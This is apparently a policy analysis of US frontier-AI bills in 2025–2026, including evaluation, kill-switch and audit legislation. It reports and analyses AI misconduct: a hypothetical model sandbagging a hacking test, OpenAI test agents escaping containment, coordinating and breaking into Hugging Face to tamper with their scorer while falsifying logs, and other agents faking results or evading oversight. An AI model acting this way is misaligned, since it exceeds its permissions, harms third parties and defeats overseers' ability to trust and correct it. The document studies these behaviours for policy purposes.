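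The bill defines scheming as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, such as hiding its true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. An attempt counts as an adverse incident even if it fails, as when a model tries to switch off its monitoring software but the software keeps running.

The sponsors emphasised these risks less when they presented the bill to the public. In the announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025), *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, both senators spoke about civil liberties and labour, and neither mentioned loss of control. According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), a memo they shared with reporters did mention it. The bill's list of adverse incidents includes both damage to the labour market and scheming.

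### A model that deceives its evaluators

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and tests how well it can break into computer networks. The model fails tasks that it completes easily in other settings, and the engineers conclude that it recognised the test and deliberately did badly. This is scheming under the bill, because the model hid its capabilities from the people who built it. It is probably also a loss-of-control scenario, because the engineers had instructed the model to do its best.

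The company would have to provide whatever the department requests. The bill's list of materials does not mention test results, but it includes detailed information on "other aspects" of the system, which is broad enough to cover them. However, the company would not have to disclose the failed tests unless the department asked about them.

The department would have to offer its own classified tests, using adversarial testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers and, where feasible, outside assessors and blind evaluations. If the tests revealed deception, the department would have to give the company a formal report on the risks. It would also have to recommend ways to contain the model and reduce the danger, and cover scheming in its next report to Congress.

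The department might not discover such a deception. The company's engineers noticed it because they could compare the test with the model's ordinary work. Government testers who saw the model only under test conditions could easily conclude that it was bad at hacking. Access to the weights and training data would help, but only if the department had staff who knew what to look for.

The definition of scheming, which covers deceiving "human designers or operators", also leaves it slightly unclear whether deceiving government testers counts. Testers did not design the model, but they arguably operate it during the test, which is probably enough. The drafters could have removed the doubt by adding evaluators to the definition.

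Once the company had the department's report, it could probably release the model regardless of the findings. The bill requires a company to take part and hand over materials before deployment, but it sets no score that a model must reach, and the containment measures are only recommendations. The department might still be able to delay a release, because the bill doesn't define "participate". Officials could argue that a company has not participated until they finish testing, and the bill gives them no deadline. A court might have to decide whether Congress intended this.

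The company could also keep using the model internally, for example to write software or train its successor, because the ban covers only access outside the developer's custody. If the model escaped during this work, the escape would not count as deployment under the bill, because nobody released the model, sold it or gave anyone access to it. The company would not have to report the escape, and the department could not order a shutdown.

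### The plan for permanent oversight

The bill leaves most decisions about regulation to a later law. The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for federal oversight of advanced AI within 360 days of enactment, and update it at least once a year. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months of testing to base the first version on.

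The recommendation would have to summarise the test results, including any evidence of self-replication, scheming or automated AI development. It would also have to propose standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, reviving the idea in the senators' 2023 outline. Other required subjects include continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and whether the government needs a new agency.

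The department would also have to assess whether AI systems could escape human control or become superintelligent. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". Congress would not have to adopt any of these options. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

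This gradual approach is defensible because the government had little test data of its own on scheming in 2025, and a licensing system based on poor tests could approve dangerous models while delaying safe ones. The drawback is that Congress might need years to turn the recommendations into law.

### Supporters and critics

Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that if Silicon Valley is right that AI may surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. Carson also welcomed the bipartisan sponsorship after a year when Congress had debated doing away with regulation of the industry, including through a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

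The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published a favourable review of the bill by a member of its governance team. The review, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), praises the bill for requiring disclosure before deployment and for treating superintelligence as a serious possibility. But it notes that the bill does not require companies to disclose anything before they start training a model or use it internally, and does not direct the department to plan for international coordination, although a superintelligence built abroad would be just as dangerous.

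The criticism about internal use matters more of the two for misaligned agents, which can do damage before anyone releases them. That criticism may be slightly overstated, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run. The department could therefore argue that it may request information during training. But it would have to know about the training, and the bill does not require companies to announce it.

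Critics thought the bill went too far. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that it would make companies spend time and money on precautions instead of on maintaining the American lead in AI. The article made the same complaint about the AI LEAD Act, a liability bill that Hawley introduced that week. It also quoted Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the evaluation bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". Ball did not oppose all regulation of frontier developers, as he had co-written the paper that proposed regulating AI companies by their size.

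Whether Ball is right depends on how officials would use the programme. The bill contains neither an approval step nor safety criteria for models to meet, although Reason described it as requiring "testing and approval before deployment" and Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that models would have to meet such criteria first. Still, the department could request almost anything, with no deadline and with deployment at stake, which would give it a good deal of leverage over companies. A fixed time limit for testing, like the 90 days in the 2024 bill, would answer much of this objection.

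Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a blog on security regulation, reached a similar conclusion. It acknowledged that the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate, but called the combination of compulsory disclosure and fines "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into an active one. It also noted that the bill provides no new funding. That could undermine the programme from the start, because testing frontier models requires expensive computing and specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

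### The push for a vote in September 2026

The Senate Commerce Committee received the bill the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no further action as of June 2026. That summer's incidents gave the sponsors a new argument. In September, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. Days later, he and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote.

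The senators wrote in their letter that recent hacking by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. They added, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The incidents supported the case for independent testing, but they also showed the bill's weakest point, which was that a ban on deployment would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face during a test. If government testers had examined the same models, they might have noticed the agents' tendencies earlier, but the bill would not have required OpenAI to wait for their findings before running its own tests.

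The letter met resistance from Republican leaders. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the November elections. Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

Some advocates of regulation wanted more than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would provide federal evaluations but no binding standards. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government safety standards. Senate negotiators were by then discussing a broader draft with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe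 models* (2026).

By the end of the month, Hawley was focusing on liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he told a Senate hearing on 30 September that he did not know whether AI was an existential threat, but that companies should pay for the harm their agents cause. The evaluation bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends.

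## The Hugging Face breach and the AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The sponsors presented the bill as a response to the breach, but it is doubtful whether the bill as written would cover it.

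### What happened in the breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In mid-July it announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its computers over the weekend of 11 July. The system took more than 17,000 actions and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. The company found no evidence of changes to the public models and datasets on its platform. It did not yet know whose AI model was responsible.

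On 21 July, OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers. They had been taking an internal evaluation that measures hacking ability by prompting models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other, but they found ways to get both. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress attributed the incident to roughly 200 impossible test tasks, saying that the agents bypassed the constraints instead of failing the tasks.

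Three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within hours but wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by obvious cheating. The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and infrastructure that the agents could share.

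In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for surveillance footage that could expose them. The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, though the researchers found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This was reward hacking on a much larger scale than in the coding tests Gui and METR had studied. An unreleased internal model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

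The researchers took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company responded. Axios reports that OpenAI had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May. The researchers went through about 1,300 transcripts in six days, relying heavily on AI agents, including one that had participated in the hack. They do not believe it deceived them but could not confirm this. Their account is therefore the best available evidence of the agents' motive, but it is not conclusive.

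### The other disclosures, and what lawmakers drew from them

By 6 August, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to a CNBC report reproduced in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). OpenAI also had the RubyGems and German wiki incidents that concerned European officials. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR asked that outside experts lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police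 during internal testing, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*.

Lawmakers used the Hugging Face breach to push for mandatory incident reporting and testing before deployment, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Moran had already introduced an incident-reporting bill in June. He and Lieu now argued that companies should also be required to be able to stop their models, and that the government needed clear authority to order a shutdown.

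Lieu also had in mind a case from June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, its announcement of the bill, that the government had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down the systems. The office claimed that the bill would address the problems behind both episodes.

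### Which companies and models the bill covers

The copy of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. This may explain why parts of the text fit the breach poorly.

The bill, H.R. 9917, applies to "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. If a developer used 40 million hours of chip time, the computation would cost $120 million at $3 an hour, and the bill would cover the system. If the price fell to $2, the same computation would cost $80 million, below the threshold. The bill does not state whether the relevant price is the one at the time of training or the current one. If it is the current one, a fall in prices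 could remove a model from the law's coverage even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

A company also has to meet three conditions to be a "covered entity":

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to third parties through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

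The first condition could cover a large company that builds agents on someone else's model. The EU's rules for general-purpose models usually don't cover such a company unless it modifies the model heavily. The bill exempts companies that operate or provide the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

### What a covered company must do

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue rules requiring every covered company to maintain the technical ability to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, suspend accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. The department would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects government networks and helps companies protect theirs.

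In writing the rules, the department would have to consider a graduated approach, in which the response depends on how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might first slow the model down, then disable one of its capabilities, and only later suspend it. It might also move services that depend on the model to an earlier version or a backup, so that a hospital that uses the model to schedule operations, for example, could keep working while the developer investigates. The department would also have to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

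The bill requires companies to maintain these capabilities but doesn't expressly require them to test or demonstrate that they work, so a company could discover during an emergency that its shutdown procedure fails. In November, a panel of experts convened by California's governor proposed a duty for large developers to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The federal bill gives CISA 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns, twice the time it allows for the binding rules.

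Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. That is a long time when an agent can take thousands of actions in a weekend, and three times as long as the EU's Code of Practice allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so the public might not learn of an incident unless the company or the government chose to disclose it.

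### The four kinds of covered incident

A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It can take any of four forms:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
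- A loss-of-control scenario occurs.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

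The definition introduces its examples with "including", so other unintended goals would also count. Reuters' *AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers* describes the definition as covering a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the general wording does not mention risk. If the software-repair agent that learned to pass tests by finding the answers did this while working for a paying customer, it would be pursuing an unintended goal outside testing, and its developer might have to file a report. A widely used model could produce many such cases. The department would probably need to specify which ones it wants reported, or serious reports could get lost among trivial ones.

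### The emergency order and the penalties

If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has occurred, the department may order the company to act. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm to the department that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. The Secretary must also report the order to Congress.

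A company that disagrees has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Keeping an order in force during an appeal makes sense because a dangerous agent could do a lot of damage in that time. However, the bill does not set an expiry date for orders or a test for lifting them, so a mistaken order could harm the company and everyone who relies on its model.

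Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department would first have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. Small violations and technical defects wouldn't count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery. The bill doesn't create a right for victims to sue, although FOX 13 Seattle described it as making developers legally responsible for harm their software causes.

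The maximum fines would be largest relative to revenue for the smallest covered companies. The table compares the fines with average daily revenue at three revenue levels, the lowest of which is the bill's threshold.

| Annual revenue | Average revenue per day | $2 million fine as a share | $20 million fine as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 million | 146% | 1,460% |
| $20 billion | $55 million | 4% | 37% |
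| $60 billion | $164 million | 1% | 12% |

The fines are not a complete deterrent. If a shutdown order stopped most of the sales of a company earning $20 billion a year, the company could lose more per day by obeying than it would pay in fines for defying the order. The department can also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for relief, such as an order to comply. A company that ignored a court order would face far more serious consequences.

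### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The breach would fit the bill's definitions fairly well if the bill did not exclude testing. OpenAI is large enough to be a covered entity, and the agents were pursuing a goal it had not intended. OpenAI had asked them to hack only within the test, not to break into another company to manipulate the scorer.

| Kind of covered incident | How the breach compares |
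|---|---|
| Sabotage of a shutdown instruction | The investigators' summary does not describe any |
| At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Hugging Face reported access to internal data and credentials, not harm on this scale |
| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Agents falsified some records of their actions, but within OpenAI's own test infrastructure |
| Loss-of-control scenario | Agents entered another company's systems in pursuit of a goal OpenAI did not intend |

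The exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" makes sense because testers deliberately put models in situations where they might resist a shutdown or deceive a monitor, and a company that had to report every such result to the government might run fewer tests. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began during a test, and asks whether the bill would cover it.

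The bill's definition of red-teaming supports an argument that the intrusion would be a covered incident. Red-teaming must take place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. On this reading, the agents were outside the red-teaming exercise once they left OpenAI's systems. The attempts to falsify records inside the test would not be covered.

OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", a term it does not define or limit to controlled environments. The company had designed the evaluation, assigned the tasks and set up a scorer, and the agents were still working on those tasks when they attacked. A court might accept this argument if it took "outside" to refer to the purpose of the activity. But that reading would be odd, because a company with poor containment could avoid the reporting duty by showing that its agents had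 escaped from a test. A break-in at a company that never agreed to take part is also hard to describe as structured testing. The exclusion is better read as ending when the agents leave the test environment, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to that effect.

The bill may also not cover the model that did most of the hacking, because that model was unreleased and the bill requires that a company offer its technology to third parties. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties, but the text is less clear. A "covered technology" is any AI system that exceeds the cost threshold, whether or not anyone can buy access to it. The third-party requirement appears in the definition of the company. One could therefore argue that OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells, and that its duties extend to all of its models above the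 cost threshold, including unreleased ones.

The opposite argument relies on the phrase "such technology". A covered entity is a company that operates a covered technology, makes "such technology" available and earns revenue from "such technology". This could mean that each model must meet the conditions separately. But then a new model would have no revenue from the previous year, and the bill would exempt it until at least the next January, by which time the developer might have replaced it. Congress probably didn't want a law on the most advanced models to leave out the newest ones, so the company-wide reading makes more sense. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol might also give the department grounds to act without settling the question.

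Even if the bill had applied, it would probably not have stopped the attack. OpenAI disclosed its models' role about a week after the period the investigators studied. If OpenAI first learned of the incident that day, it would have had until 5 August to report it. The department could then have ordered OpenAI to suspend the models and preserve their records, which might have prevented another attack and helped investigators. To stop the attack itself, OpenAI would have had to notice it in time, and the bill does not expressly require companies to monitor their agents.

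### Three further limits

Under the bill, the government can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. In Lieu's announcement, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation described the bill as letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. MacKenzie writes more precisely in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that an order could follow a serious incident that "has occurred". The bill mentions credible risk only in connection with the companies' own shutdown capabilities.

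The department could not have used the new power in the export control episode, because researchers finding a way around a model's safeguards is not one of the four kinds of incident. Lieu's office was therefore wrong to suggest that the bill would have replaced the awkward use of export law, at least as far as the order is concerned. This limit is less severe for misaligned agents, because an agent that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides from a monitor creates a covered incident even if nobody is hurt. The department could then intervene before the agent does serious damage.

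**Revenue counts only from the preceding year.** A new company that released its first model in March 2027 and earned $2 billion from it by December would have no duties under the default definition until January 2028, even if the model were dangerous from the start. A company that used a powerful model only internally and sold nothing would remain exempt indefinitely.

Lieu told CNBC that the bill would not affect open-weight models as currently written, and he called them "a difficult problem". A developer that also offers its model as a hosted service could still shut down that service, but not other people's copies. It would have the same difficulty if an agent copied its own weights to an outside server. The bill lists gaining unauthorised access to the weights as an example of loss of control, but the developer might no longer control every copy by the time the department issued an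 order.

Open-weight models can also help victims of an attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the breach with commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked much of the work. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. An outright ban on open-weight models would have denied the company this tool.

### What the department could change by rule

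The department would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It would have to consider national security, what the models can do, how companies make their weights available, and the burden on small businesses. It could probably lower the revenue threshold, count the current year's revenue, or cover models that a company uses only internally. It might also cover companies that publish weights, though no rule could give them control over copies that others have already downloaded.

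This is much more flexible than the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill, under which Congress would have to approve a change to the definition of a developer. But a later administration could also narrow the definitions until they covered almost nobody.

Roll Call reports that CISA would determine which security incidents, companies and models the bill covers. But the bill's text provides for updates to only two definitions, and "covered incident", "loss-of-control scenario" and "red-teaming" are not among them. The department could explain how it interprets the exclusion for testing, but it could not remove the exclusion. Congress would therefore have to fix the problem that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

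### The case for the bill

Five advocacy groups endorsed the bill when Lieu and Moran introduced it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can presumably cut off that access already. The bill would add a duty to keep that ability as systems become more complicated, including when other businesses depend on a model and nobody wants to switch it off.

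Carson said a reliable off switch should be a condition for deploying advanced AI. His argument is strongest for models already in use, because the bill lets companies deploy a model without the government first inspecting its off switch.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can stop their agents will win customers who would otherwise hesitate. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", he said. Without a law, however, customers' preferences may not give a company enough reason to be careful, because it suffers only part of the harm when its agents attack somebody else, as happened to Hugging Face.

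Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute made a national security argument. He said that in controlled tests, advanced models had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. Such results are a reason to have a working shutdown procedure before release, although the bill would not count such behaviour in a controlled test as a covered incident.

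ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, considers the bill a first step. Its US director, Connor Leahy, said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. A shutdown order would be of little use against a system that could prevent people from carrying it out, which is why some groups want limits on developing such systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment on the bill, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC in June that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella publicly supported human-controlled kill switches for agents, though that differs from supporting a federal power to order their use.

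### The case against it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, made several objections to the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He doubted that the breach was a case of AI going rogue because, he said, by most accounts the system had done what its developer directed. He said this in July, before the independent investigation. Its findings count against him, because OpenAI had not directed its agents to attack another company or tamper with the scorer. He also thought it very unlikely that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and the timing of the breach supports him.

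Thierer expects a legal minimum to create "a false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard instead of competing to be safer. The bill would not prevent companies from doing more, but its text gives his worry some basis, because a company could perhaps comply on paper by having a shutdown procedure it has never tried.

He also warned that American law does not govern Chinese systems and could put American developers at a disadvantage. Lieu says the bill does not slow model development, and he compared it to crash testing for cars. The comparison is loose because carmakers crash-test cars before selling them, while the bill does not require any tests. The bill's definition of a covered entity isn't limited to American companies, so a Chinese company that earned enough from a hosted service would have the same duties. But Chinese developers that only release open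 weights would not, so part of Thierer's objection still holds.

His most serious concern is that a government able to switch off an information system could use the power against speech it dislikes. According to Reason, similar fears helped defeat a proposed "internet kill switch" in 2010. The bill's covered-incident requirement, proportionality rule, report to Congress and court review offer some protection. But because a loss-of-control scenario can be any pursuit of an unintended goal, an official looking for a pretext could probably find an incident involving almost any popular model. Requiring serious actual or likely harm would make abuse harder without weakening the power in a real emergency. Foreign governments have a related worry because they use models that Washington could turn off. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats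 to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to install a kill switch but let them, rather than the government, decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligence. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay.

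Lieu and Moran's bill would also leave the switch itself with companies, though the department could order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the department would have no direct access to developers' servers and that the company would carry out any order. A developer usually knows its system better than officials do, but it also loses money from a shutdown and may be slow to admit a problem. A power to order a shutdown is useful mainly when a company hesitates or refuses. California's expert panel recommended a state power for cases in which companies refuse to act, the same week the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks.

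Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said that a kill switch is "not enough" and that the industry should focus on continuous automated monitoring of advanced models, according to FOX 13 Seattle. The breach supports his view, since a switch is useful only once somebody knows to use it. But monitoring would be just as incomplete without a reliable way to stop a model. Cotra thinks that securing test environments is a losing battle as agents become more capable, and that developers need to learn to train models that aren't motivated to cheat.

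### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. He was also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, a competing House proposal, would give emergency powers to the Commerce Department instead.

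Moran became a co-chair of the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which had more than two dozen members by the start of December. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus intends to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. On 4 December, AP reported that the ideas some lawmakers supported for the next Congress included a duty to preserve a kill switch.

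## The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over state laws, 2025 to November 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Their bill would require developers of frontier models to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours, and the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that threatens a catastrophe. The bill would also take away states' power to set their own rules on safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. This override of state law, called preemption, has drawn more opposition than the safety rules.

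### Why preemption became the price of federal rules

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier models before Congress passed any. Technology groups complain that differing state rules are expensive to follow, while Democrats have largely resisted weakening the state laws, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, neither side can easily get its way alone. A deal would probably have to combine federal safety rules with some limit on state laws.

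Attempts to pass preemption without safety rules failed. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the moratorium, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

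In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the administration still needed Congress to preempt them. The White House set out a framework for federal legislation in March 2026, and PYMNTS reported that Republican leaders hoped to add preemption to a package of children's online safety bills.

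On 4 June, Obernolte and Trahan released a different proposal, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that paired preemption of state laws with binding duties for the largest developers. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but they could still have regulated how people use them. The federal transparency and audit duties would also have expired after those three years unless Congress renewed them.

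Two industry associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Its critics included the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Ted Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

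Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill. They narrowed the preemption to three subjects but dropped the three-year limit. Saxena reports that Trahan's office had said the June draft would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The FRONTIER Act would probably not affect that law, because the act preempts only rules connected with catastrophic risk.

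### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by training computation, revenue and spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which companies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys, and report critical safety incidents |
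| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, undergo a yearly audit, and send regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Hire an independent verification organization |

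The lowest tier has no revenue requirement, so it would cover a laboratory that trains a frontier model but sells nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover such a company. But the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on development and earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or let auditors in.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules and receive the reports. This official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising the thresholds may help if computation keeps getting cheaper and ordinary models exceed the current ones, but it would not help if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less training. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be as capable as today's largest, only Congress could bring its developer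 under the law.

The bill also authorises no money for the new office, apart from fees that cover the cost of the register. The June draft would have put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, in charge and given it $300 million over three years.

### What the auditors would check

A large developer's framework would have to explain how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it secures the model's weights and how it responds to incidents. It would also have to cover decisions about both internal use and release. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment, and developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year.

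The yearly audit checks only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. For very large developers, the independent verification organization assesses whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, an auditor might value a model's benefits at $50 billion and estimate a 1% chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster. The model would pass, because the expected loss would be $10 billion. Many people would reject that bargain, especially because the developer would collect much of the benefit while the public carried the risk. The estimates would also be very uncertain, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds.

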